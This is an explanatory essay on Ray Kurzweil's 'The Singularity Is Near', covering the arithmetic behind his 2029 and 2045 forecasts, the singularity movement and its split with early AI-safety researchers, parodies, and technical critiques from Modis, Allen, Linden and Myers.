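# "The Singularity Is Near": Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book, its 2024 sequel and the dates 2029 and 2045

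## The 2005 book and the arithmetic behind 2029 and 2045

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, is a book about the future of computing and its effects on people. People still argue over the dates of two of its forecasts. Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from a person. He also predicted that around 2045 people would merge with machine intelligence vastly more powerful than their own, a transformation he called the Singularity. He kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

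Kurzweil began forecasting to plan products. His publisher's biography credits him with work on text recognition, speech recognition and musical synthesisers. In the 1970s he concluded that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, even when they work. He began to model how quickly processors, memory and storage were improving so that he could design for the parts that would exist when a product shipped. By the 1980s he was extending the same models to 2010, 2020 and beyond. The book's argument resembles that exercise. It centres on a chart of how much computing $1,000 buys, with the Singularity as a point far up the line.

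### "Singularity" before Kurzweil

The term "singularity" was in use before Kurzweil's book. In a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased von Neumann's remark that technology was speeding up in a way that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark concerns acceleration in general and doesn't mention thinking machines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and the machine that starts it "the last invention that man need ever make".

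Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote about a technological singularity in a 1983 magazine article and a 1986 novel, then set out the idea in a 1993 essay for a NASA symposium. He used the term for the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to people, whether or not they take part in the change. He expected the change to be as large as the step from the lower animals to humans, "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

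Kurzweil quotes all three men but differs from them on who will exist after the Singularity. He expects microscopic robots in the capillaries of the brain to link neurons with computers. The artificial part of a person's thinking would then at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same, so most of the person's thinking would soon happen outside biology. He insists that the result would still be a human civilisation, and he finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to see past the event horizon. His Singularity is a singularity only by analogy with the mathematical kind. The function 1/x grows past every limit as x approaches zero, whereas Kurzweil's growth rates stay finite and only look vertical to people who have not enhanced themselves.

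The merger of human and machine intelligence is the fifth of six epochs in Kurzweil's scheme. The first four are physics and chemistry, biology, brains, and technology. In the sixth, the merged intelligence spreads from Earth until it fills the universe.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. He had already set out the idea in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and a short statement, *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), which describes it as positive feedback. The methods that come out of one stage of evolution are used to create the next stage, which therefore goes faster. Computers are the clearest example. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2005 they used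 workstations that worked out many details of the next generation.

Any particular technology runs out, and Kurzweil builds that in. Each one follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a limit. Computing had used five technologies by 2005: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and by then transistors had a foothold in portable radios and were ready to take over. Kurzweil gave flat silicon chips at least another decade. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits, most likely of carbon nanotubes, to come next. Seen from far enough away, a chain of S-curves looks like one unbroken exponential. The law is therefore a claim that a replacement will turn up in time, every time, and the evidence from computing is four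 handovers. (Critics had a good deal to say about whether that makes a law.)

Kurzweil also argues that the growth rate itself is rising. He measures price-performance, the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. By his data, it doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years around the middle and every year by 2005. He attributes the acceleration to growing investment, because as computing gets cheaper, more people find it worthwhile to spend money on improving it. The industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s and took in more than a trillion dollars a year when Kurzweil was writing.

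Kurzweil also holds that the pace of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, which is easy to confuse with this yearly doubling. From this slower rate he derives his much-repeated line that the twenty-first century will contain some twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of 2000. He supports it with charts of milestones from the first cells to the World Wide Web. He calculates 2045 without any of this, using only price-performance, spending and an estimate of the brain's computing capacity.

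The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts the feedback into equations. V is the velocity of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is world knowledge, or as much of it as bears on designing and building computers, and t is time. Kurzweil assumes that computers improve in proportion to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of computers:

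V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is

W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and the c's are constants. This is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computation, and lets them grow exponentially too:

N = c₃ exp(c₄t)

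dW/dt = c₂NV

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)]

Now there is an exponential inside the exponential, which he calls double exponential growth.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption of proportionality. If knowledge instead grows at the rate Wᵃ, the outcome depends on a. With a = 1, growth is exponential, as above. With a greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil considers this case but sets it aside because matter and energy appear to be finite. With a less than 1, as would be expected if every discovery made the next one harder to find, knowledge grows only as a power of t and each doubling takes longer than the last. Kurzweil thinks proportionality is a cautious assumption because innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better algorithm each speed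 up the machine by its own factor. This is only weak support for a law. The equations also give no dates, because their constants have no values, so Kurzweil uses the price data for those.

### From one brain to 2045

To turn a price trend into a date, Kurzweil has to estimate how much computing a brain does. He measures this in calculations per second (cps) and collects estimates from people who had already imitated a small part of the nervous system in software.

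The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina. Its image-processing layer makes about ten million detections of edges and motion each second, and Moravec estimated from his own robot-vision programs that each detection takes about a hundred computer instructions. That comes to a billion instructions per second for 0.02 grams of neurons. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Lloyd Watts, who modelled hearing, needed 10¹¹ calculations per second (cps) to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions responsible hold at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so his work also implies about 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain. A simulation at the University of Texas used 10⁸ cps for ten thousand neurons of the cerebellum, which scales up to 10¹⁵ cps for a hundred billion neurons.

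These estimates all assume that the rest of the brain needs about as much computation per gram or per neuron as the part that is understood. Kurzweil allows a margin for that by using the highest estimate. In a talk two years after the book, Kurzweil (2007) said that he had four derivations, ranging from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ cps, and used the top figure. He uses 10¹⁶ for ordinary human ability but allows 10¹⁹ for a faithful copy of a particular person's mind, which might need every neuron in detail. Multiplying 10¹⁶ by ten billion people, a generous rounding of the roughly six billion then alive, gives 10²⁶ cps for all of humanity.

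If Kurzweil's exponential trend holds, even a large underestimate of the computing a brain needs has a limited effect on his forecast. The delay would be about eight years if the brain needs a thousand times more computing than he estimated, fifteen if it needs a million times more, and twenty-one if it needs a billion times more.

A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the computing power added each year is a billion times what $1,000 buys.

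| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| What $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| World spending on computation in a year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Computing power produced in that year | 10²⁶ cps | 10³⁵ cps |
| Compared with all human brains (10²⁶ cps) | equal | a billion times more |

Kurzweil put the world's spending on computing at a little over $100 billion a year in 2005 and expected it to reach a trillion by 2030. At that point, each year's machines would match all living human brains. He doesn't call this the Singularity because it is not yet a profound enough expansion of intelligence. He sets the date at 2045, about fifteen years later, when a year's production would equal a billion times all human intelligence. Some popular summaries, including one in an online encyclopedia, say that $1,000 alone would buy this billionfold amount. In Kurzweil's calculation, $1,000 buys the equivalent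 of all human intelligence once, and the billionfold figure comes from spending a trillion dollars.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ cps, equivalent to one brain, by around 2020. Reaching 10²⁶ cps for the same price in 2045 would require a ten-billion-fold increase in price-performance. That is about 33 doublings in 25 years, or one roughly every nine months. At the yearly doubling he reports for 2005, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ cps until about 2053. The 2045 date therefore depends on the exponential growth rate itself rising.

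Kurzweil's intermediate figures are less consistent than the final date suggests. A steady path from 2020 to 2045 passes 10²⁰ cps per $1,000 in 2030. In his questions and answers about the book, *A singularity q + a* (2005), Kurzweil puts 2030 at a thousand brains, which is 10¹⁹. The calculation for the early 2030s uses 10¹⁷, though he adds that special-purpose chips and idle machines on the internet would probably raise it to 10²⁰. If the cautious 10¹⁷ were right, price-performance would then have to double every five or six months to reach the 2045 figure on time.

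The appendix has yet another answer. There Kurzweil fits a curve to the twentieth-century data, with S as the cps that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^[6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00]

By this formula, $1,000 buys the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. For 2045, it gives about 10²⁴·⁴ cps per $1,000, so a trillion dollars would buy about 24 million times all human intelligence. The four-year discrepancy is small for a forecast of this kind, but the book gives both 2045 and 2049 for the same milestone, and 2045 is the date that caught on.

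It also isn't obvious that the milestone means anything. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, finds no reason why the disruption should come at a billion times human intelligence. The number makes some sense as an upper bound, since something drastic ought to have happened by then. It is harder to see why machines equal to all of humanity in the early 2030s would fail to transform human life. In his questions and answers, Kurzweil describes the Singularity as the time when progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow, which the arithmetic doesn't measure. With a doubling every nine months, a threshold of a million times human intelligence would move the date to about 2037, and a threshold of a trillion times would move it to the early 2050s.

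AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil wants to compare all machine intelligence with all human intelligence, but counts only the machines built in one year. This confuses yearly production with total stock, but it has little effect on the date. Output grows so fast that the computers from all earlier years add up to only about two-thirds of the current year's output, and including them brings the date forward by about seven months.

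### The separate case for 2029

A machine as fast as a brain would still need suitable software to pass a Turing test. Kurzweil wrote that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected $1,000 to buy the hardware by around 2020 and the software to take about a decade longer, until the end of the 2020s.

Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. Researchers would scan it in ever finer detail, work out how each region transforms its signals, and write programs that do the same, rather than copy somebody's brain into a supercomputer. He thought that understanding the brain's methods would keep adding to AI's tools until machines could match people at the things people still did better, above all recognising patterns. He called it "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

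Kurzweil's evidence in 2005 came from brain scanning and brain modeling. Scanning resolution was doubling about every year by his charts, and the databases of scans were growing at a similar pace. Researchers had also built working models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, including the cerebellum, which holds more than half of the brain's neurons. IBM was starting to simulate about ten thousand neurons of the cortex.

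Kurzweil also used the genome to argue that understanding the brain was a finite task. The human genome has three billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 800 million bytes, which he estimated could be compressed to between 30 and 100 million. The genetic instructions for building a brain must fit within that. An adult brain holds vastly more information, but he attributed the difference to repetition, chance and learning. He inferred that there were few enough principles for people to discover. Neuroscientists disputed how much follows from this argument.

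Kurzweil's 2029 prediction predates *The Singularity Is Near*. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), predicted that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence sometime in the first half of the twenty-first century. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was more specific, with separate chapters of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In the 2019 chapter, computers are reported to pass the Turing test, though not under rigorous conditions, and $4,000 buys the computing power of one brain. By 2029, machines pass routinely and $1,000 buys the computing power of a thousand brains. The choice of 2029 may be partly due to that layout, since the nearest alternatives were 2019 and 2099. He has kept the date since. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes him from an interview: "The year 2029 is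 the consistent date I've predicted".

His hardware dates had been less steady. In an earlier column, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he expected a personal computer built as a neural network to match the brain in 2012. His estimate of the brain's capacity, 2 × 10¹⁶ cps, was practically the same as in 2005, but he assumed that each round of chip improvement would double both the number of computing elements and their speed, quadrupling the machine's power every eighteen months. A slower growth rate moved the milestone to around 2020.

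Software has no growth rate that anyone could correct in this way. AI Impacts identifies this as a gap in Kurzweil's argument. He shows that knowledge of the brain is growing quickly in some sense, but never measures how many years remain or compares that with the hardware curve. Scanner resolution could double every year and still nobody might know how much resolution is enough, or how long it takes to get from a good scan to a working theory.

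The book's closest thing to a measure of progress is the number of brain regions that have been modelled. If there are 300 regions, going from two dozen to all of them takes fewer than four doublings. Kurzweil allowed twenty years for this, which may be less generous than it looks, because a region counts as modelled even if the program captures only one of its functions, and researchers presumably began with the regions that were easiest to study. AI Impacts thinks that settling the question would require better measures of progress in neuroscience and a clearer idea of how much that progress matters for building AI.

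## How the title became a label for a movement and a target of parody

Kurzweil's book came out in September 2005. By the end of 2006, there was a conference for its readers, and the film-maker Barry Ptolemy had licensed the rights.

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford on 13 May 2006. Kurzweil started it with the investor Peter Thiel and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence ran it. Nine days before the summit, a supporter, Mitchell Howe (2006), wrote in *Singularity Summit 05-13-06*, "This is our Woodstock." He also recommended it to non-geeks who wanted a say in "the upcoming end of the world as we know it".

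Ptolemy's documentary, *Transcendent Man*, premiered at the Tribeca Film Festival on 28 April 2009. It follows Kurzweil as he explains his predictions, and includes interviews with people who find them alarming. One is the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who expects a war between those who want to build godlike machines and those who want to stop them. Most of the publicity came two years later. On 3 February 2011 the film had a public screening in New York's Time-Life Building, and *Time* magazine ran a cover story on the Singularity the same week. Its writer, Lev Grossman, called the idea "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth". The headline, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", linked immortality to a date that Kurzweil had calculated from the price of computers.

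Kurzweil directed a film also called *The Singularity Is Near*. It mixes interviews with a story in which Ramona, his robotic avatar, becomes a human-level AI. Festivals showed it in 2010, and it went on general release on 20 July 2012.

In 2009, Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. According to a *New York Times* article that the website Daily Grail quotes, a nine-day course cost $15,000 and a ten-week one $25,000, and students met leading figures in nanotechnology, energy, biotech and robotics as well as AI. By this point, "singularity" could mean little more than fast technical change.

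It is hard to say how big the movement became. The promotional website for the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, credits the first book with helping to start "a worldwide movement with millions of followers" and with influencing films such as *Her* and *Ex Machina*, but it gives no count of the followers and no evidence about the films.

### "Singularitarian"

The movement's name is older than the book. Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believes in the concept of a singularity. Extropians were enthusiasts who wanted technology to extend human life and abilities. The word later took on the stricter sense of an activist who works to bring the singularity about.

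Yudkowsky took up the activist sense in *The Singularitarian Principles* in 2000. He described the singularity as a secular, non-mystical event that is possible, would benefit the world, and is worth working toward. He co-founded the Singularity Institute the same year, at first hoping to bring the singularity about sooner. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned from the problem of building powerful AI to that of building friendly AI.

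Kurzweil's 2005 definition was much less demanding. He described a singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life", so a thoughtful reader of the book could qualify without doing anything further. This became the version most people knew, with the help of a bestseller, two films and a magazine cover.

### The split with early AI safety researchers

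Yudkowsky (2007) tried to sort out the confusion by dividing talk of the singularity into three schools. The first, accelerating change, holds mainly that technology feeds on itself, so people who expect only as much change as they have already seen will underestimate it. The strong form holds that change follows smooth and usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict roughly when a technology will arrive. The editors of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, name Kurzweil as the representative of this school, Vinge as that of the event horizon school and Good as that of the intelligence explosion school.

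The three core claims are broadly compatible, but the strong claims contradict each other. Kurzweil predicts that machines will reach human level in 2029 and that growth will then follow the same curve for sixteen more years. If Vinge is right about unpredictability, nobody can extend that curve past the arrival of smarter minds. If Good is right about self-improving machines, the old doubling times reflect the speed of human engineers and should stop applying once machines do the engineering. Yudkowsky made roughly this complaint in a comment on *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He called Kurzweil "in some ways a normalist" who gives self-improving AI no role except to keep the existing curve going and pictures technology as "an amazing neat product you purchase at a store".

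A later forum post, *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, rates accelerating change and the event horizon more highly than the other schools. It argues that sudden advances in AI have opened up problems without solving them outright. That may be fair for the period it covers, but it can't settle much about the intelligence explosion, which is a claim about what happens once machines can do AI research themselves.

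The disagreement about values matters more for safety. Kurzweil accepted in 2005 that AI could get out of control. His best defence was to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, because the new intelligence "will be embedded in our society and will reflect our values". This makes sense if the machines are going to be parts of people. Yudkowsky thought that somebody would have to engineer good values into the machine. Mitchell Porter, another commenter under Aaronson's post, summarised the aim by saying that the first intelligence well beyond the human level should be an ideal moral agent by standards implicit in human nature.

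The main question is whether a machine picks up decent goals from its surroundings or only from deliberate design. Kurzweil's timetable doesn't help his case, because it leaves years between 2029 and 2045 in which very capable machines have not yet merged with people.

The institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in January 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Singularity University had acquired the Singularity Summit the month before, and the institute explained that it had also agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. Its explanation didn't mention Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity, but the name clash is hard to separate from that definition, since the university, which he had co-founded, was one of the main places where the public encountered the word in his sense.

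### The Rapture comparison and TESCREAL

People were comparing the Singularity to a religion before the book came out. In February 2005 Alex Beam of *The Boston Globe* called it "a Buck Rogers vision of the hypothetical Christian Rapture", referring to some Christians' belief that Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision", and he credited the novelist Ken MacLeod with the phrase "the rapture for nerds". In 2011 the philosopher John Gray said it resembled apocalyptic myths in which a single event interrupts history and transforms the world.

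Some critics objected on political grounds. In *The Singularity Won't Save You*, Dale Carrico (2007) discusses a slogan modelled on the bumper sticker "The Rapture Is Not an Exit Strategy". He objects that people use talk of ever-faster technology to dismiss public deliberation, precaution and ordinary regulation. Someone could accept all of Kurzweil's charts and still share this objection.

Kurzweil did much to invite the comparison with religion. He writes in the book that evolution moves towards greater knowledge, beauty and love, which people believe God has without limit, and that leaving biology behind is therefore a spiritual undertaking. At the end of *Transcendent Man* he considers whether God exists and answers "not yet". But he denies that his forecast is a faith, and points to the long record of exponential growth in computing.

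The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have more recently used the label in a hostile way. The S in their acronym TESCREAL stands for singularitarianism, and the other letters for transhumanism, Extropianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres treat these as a bundle of overlapping movements, trace it to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that it drives much of the effort to build human-level AI. Their grouping puts Kurzweil back together with the safety researchers who had spent years distinguishing their views from his.

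The blogger Scott Alexander answers criticism of this general kind in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017). He was responding to an article whose author dwelt on the class, race, politics and presumed sexual frustrations of singularitarians but, he complains, offered no argument about whether a singularity would happen. His post isn't about religion, but the same reply applies to religious comparisons, since a forecast can resemble the Rapture and still be correct.

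The resemblance has some bearing on how far to trust the forecaster, because anybody who hopes to live forever has a motive to read the charts generously. A large number of believers is weak evidence if they all share that hope. This is a reason to check the charts with extra care, but the resemblance can't show whether they are wrong. Gebru and Torres's history may explain why people are trying to build such machines, and it may be a reason to object to the project, but it also can't show whether 2029 is too early.

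### The altered titles

In the month Kurzweil's book was published, Daniel Davies, who wrote for the group blog Crooked Timber, joked that everything in it would come true and that everyone would also have a pony, "a super technonanopony". The economist John Quiggin, who wrote for the same blog, explains in *Singularity draft review* (2005) that Davies based the joke on a link about the expected value of extreme forecasts.

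Quiggin argues in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) that even a small chance of extremely fast growth makes a big difference to an average forecast. Quiggin estimated that technical progress in communications had jumped to 70 per cent a year around 1990. If the whole economy had a 1 per cent chance of growing at that rate for ten years, and otherwise grew at 3 per cent, it would end up about 200 times its original size in the fast case and about 1.3 times in the slow one. The average would be about 3.3 times, with three-fifths of that coming from the 1 per cent chance. A pundit can therefore always raise the average by predicting something bigger.

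Quiggin was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but he took the small chance seriously. If demand for computing rises proportionally more than the price falls, computing takes up a growing share of the economy and raises overall growth. He thought this case was worth planning for. If demand rises less than that, computing becomes nearly free and stops mattering much to growth.

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine who also appears in *Transcendent Man*, argued in "The Singularity Is Always Near" (2006) that an exponential curve has no special point. If you move ten years along the curve and rescale the vertical axis, it looks identical. An observer at any date therefore sees a flat past and a steep rise just ahead, so the steep part keeps receding. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's talk of a "knee" in the curve. It is weaker against his 2045 date, which he calculates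 from a fixed quantity of computing that a growing curve would eventually reach.

"The Singularity has happened; we call it 'the industrial revolution'", wrote the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, whose title uses the physicists' term for everything that could already have affected us. He dates its end to 1918 and lists the expected features: technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, human life changed in disorienting ways, people fused with machines, and there were vast inhuman systems for processing information, namely markets and bureaucracies, which treated people "like straw dogs". A writer at The New Atlantis admired the passage but doubted that a Singularity could happen without anyone noticing. Shalizi's list is a good argument against looser definitions of the Singularity, such as change so rapid and deep that it transforms human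 life irreversibly. It does not undermine Kurzweil's forecast of machine intelligence, since no machine before 1918 could pass a Turing test.

Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, used the title "The Singularity Isn't Near" for a more technical attack in 2011. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, followed with "The Singularity May Never Be Near" in 2016. Walsh accepts that machines may come to surpass people but doubts that they would then improve themselves without limit. He argues that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks much faster still won't play chess. Although his title plays on Kurzweil's, his argument is aimed mainly at Good's intelligence explosion.

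Aaronson is the friendliest of the parodists. He shares Kurzweil's wish to abolish disease and death and concedes that the "Rapture of the Nerds" breaks no known law of physics, but he disputes the date. In his own field, he writes, people can state a problem with perfect clarity and still have no idea how far away the solution is, and for human-level AI even the easier preliminary questions were unanswered. If forced to guess, he would have said "many more centuries or millennia". He also doubts that future AIs would be as far beyond human understanding as people are beyond a dog's. Any computer above a certain threshold can simulate any other, only more slowly, so people might still follow later history in extreme slow motion. This argument applies more to Vinge than to Kurzweil.

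In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky also addressed the date, saying he thought Aaronson was mistaking not knowing how to build AI for knowing that it was a long way off. He wrote that powered flight still looked fifty years away or impossible when it was five years away.

Aaronson has since accepted much of this. In *On being wrong about AI*, from December 2023, he retracted a similar view from a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, where he had said that human-level AI might take thousands of years. He had thought he was being radically uncertain, but he had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted a dramatic change. He names Kurzweil among the few who foresaw what neural networks would do. In his own defence, he adds that Kurzweil's other predictions, such as 2045, were "so absurdly precise" that it seemed no sound method could have produced them. He also considers Yudkowsky only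 partly right, because Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a key to AI, and the progress came from making neural networks bigger.

His own titles have changed too. In a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, Aaronson reported that AI had reached his speciality, proofs about the power of quantum computers. GPT-5 had helped him get unstuck after several wrong attempts, much as a graduate student might. He called the post *The QMA Singularity*, after a class of problems in quantum computing. In May 2026, after an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, he titled another post *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*.

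## What critics said was wrong with the argument, and how Kurzweil replied

Besides the jokes, critics made several technical objections to Kurzweil's forecasts, and he answered many of them in print.

### Growth levels off

The physicist Paul Davies objected in a 2006 review for *Nature* that exponential growth never lasts. Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, worked the objection out in mathematical detail. Modis is a physicist and forecaster who had reviewed Kurzweil's book for a forecasting journal. He starts from a rule that describes rabbits in a fenced field as well as sales of a new product: growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. The solution is the logistic formula, which draws an S-curve:

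X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula reduces to ordinary exponential growth:

X(t) ≈ M e^(α(t − t₀))

The exponential exceeds the S-curve by a fraction p/(1 − p), where p is the share of the ceiling already reached. That gap is about 1 per cent when p is 1 per cent, 15 per cent when p is 13 per cent, and 100 per cent at the midpoint. Modis thinks most people would notice a gap of 15 per cent, but a gap that size would be hard to see on Kurzweil's charts, whose scales cover many factors of ten.

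Forecasters can't work out the ceiling from early data either, although they can measure how fast something is growing. If you double the ceiling, M, and move the midpoint later by one doubling time, the early part of the curve stays nearly the same.

Modis tries to avoid this problem by arguing that a process can't seriously affect society until it has reached roughly a tenth of its ceiling. If computing has already reached the explosive "knee" that Kurzweil describes, it has at most about a fourteenfold increase left. But someone has to judge when the effects became serious, and it isn't clear why a technology at a thousandth of its ceiling couldn't already matter a great deal. Modis's own forecast for the internet was wrong. He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent, with about a decade of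 slow growth before the next wave. That slowdown didn't happen, and by 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

Kurzweil answered in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) that when a technology nears its limit, pressure builds to find a replacement. He also replied directly to Modis in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, accusing him of confusing single technologies with the trend that runs across them. Kurzweil calculated that the laws of physics allow computing to improve by a further factor of trillions, about as much as it had improved since it began.

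Modis answers that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, with lulls between the steps about as long as the spurts. Kurzweil's data show no such lulls in computing, where the doubling time shortened through four changes of technology. The 2045 date requires a ten-billion-fold improvement from 2020, which also fits easily under Kurzweil's physical limit. But the date depends on how fast engineers approach that limit, which can't be worked out from how high the limit is.

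The two men had also used the same data to reach opposite conclusions. An early chart in Kurzweil's book uses a list of milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, that Modis had compiled. When Modis fitted an exponential to the list, the next milestones fell in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and change would become infinite less than a year later. With an S-curve, the next one fell in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. The exponential has plainly failed, and the S-curve was about a decade late if the AI of the early 2020s counts as a milestone on the scale of the internet. Neither fit deserves much trust, since Modis admits that he supplied the missing dates for one of his source timelines and that another consisted of his own guesses.

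### More data, but how much more understanding?

In October 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected to Kurzweil's plan to get AI software by studying the brain. They called the problem the complexity brake. Understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", they wrote (quoted in The Dish, *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011), because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen saw three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. He didn't expect any of them to produce human-level AI by 2045.

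In *The Singularity is Far* (2011), David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, made a similar point three months before Allen. He accepted that brain scanners and gene sequencers were improving exponentially and that the mind resides in the nervous system, but argued that Kurzweil confused collecting biological data with understanding biology. Sequencing the human genome had shown that people have fewer genes than expected, with more complicated regulation, but nobody could read the finished sequence and see what makes humans unique. The bigger insights, such as how chemical changes to DNA silence genes, came from slow, small-scale research.

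Linden also doubted that robots could work inside the brain. Kurzweil had expected such robots by the late 2020s, each seven microns across, or about half the width of a typical neuron's cell body. Brain cells are packed so tightly that Linden compared the robot to a Volkswagen Beetle trying to cross an endless car park of SUVs half an inch apart, with vital cables filling the gaps. The robot would also need its own power source and a way to evade the brain's immune cells. This objection affects the 2045 date more than the 2029 one, since a machine can pass a Turing test without robots in anyone's brain.

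Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book, because he cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil's reply to Modis gave a more useful answer on software. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is good evidence that software can improve as quickly as hardware. It doesn't quite answer Allen's objection, though, because mathematicians could already state the planning problem exactly and had methods for solving it, while nobody could do that for human thought.

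In the same collection, the cognitive scientists Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti turned something like the complexity brake into a model. They split intelligence into separate processes and measured how far machines fell short on each. In the model, research closes each gap over time but also uncovers new processes. In one of their examples, the number of processes grows by a fifth every five years, and the total shortfall rises even though machines are improving at every process. They chose those numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The model also assumes that each new process needs its own line of research, which turned out to be a poor description of how AI advanced.

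### Does the genome limit the brain's complexity?

Kurzweil also answered claims about complexity by pointing to the small size of the genome. The biologist PZ Myers attacked this argument in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* in 2010. He argued that a genome contains a set of molecular tools and rules for when cells should use them, not a blueprint, and that the brain takes shape through interactions between cells that biologists barely understand. In his view, somebody would also have to simulate development to get from the genome to a brain.

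Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its genes and wanted only to rebut the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that the two men agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer a brain from the genome alone. They still disagreed about whether the genome's size is evidence of the brain's complexity.

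In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers compared the argument to counting the transistors in an Intel chip and concluding that Microsoft Word must be simple. He wrote that interactions during development add information that the genome doesn't contain, and that even neurons of the same type differ in their shapes and connections in ways that matter.

Kurzweil has the stronger argument on one narrow point. If a genome, a cell and a normal environment reliably produce a working brain, then a description of all three is in a sense a description of how to make one. But the cell and the environment must be described too, and a short set of instructions can still be very hard to understand or slow to carry out. Myers's comparison works best for an adult brain, which has taken in a great deal from outside, as a computer has when somebody installs software on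 it, but Kurzweil had already allowed for that.

Myers's stronger complaint was that Kurzweil had no measure of how far neuroscience still had to go, an objection AI Impacts later made too. Myers wrote that a penny in the bank also grows exponentially, but it won't be a million dollars in twenty years.

### The route that AI took

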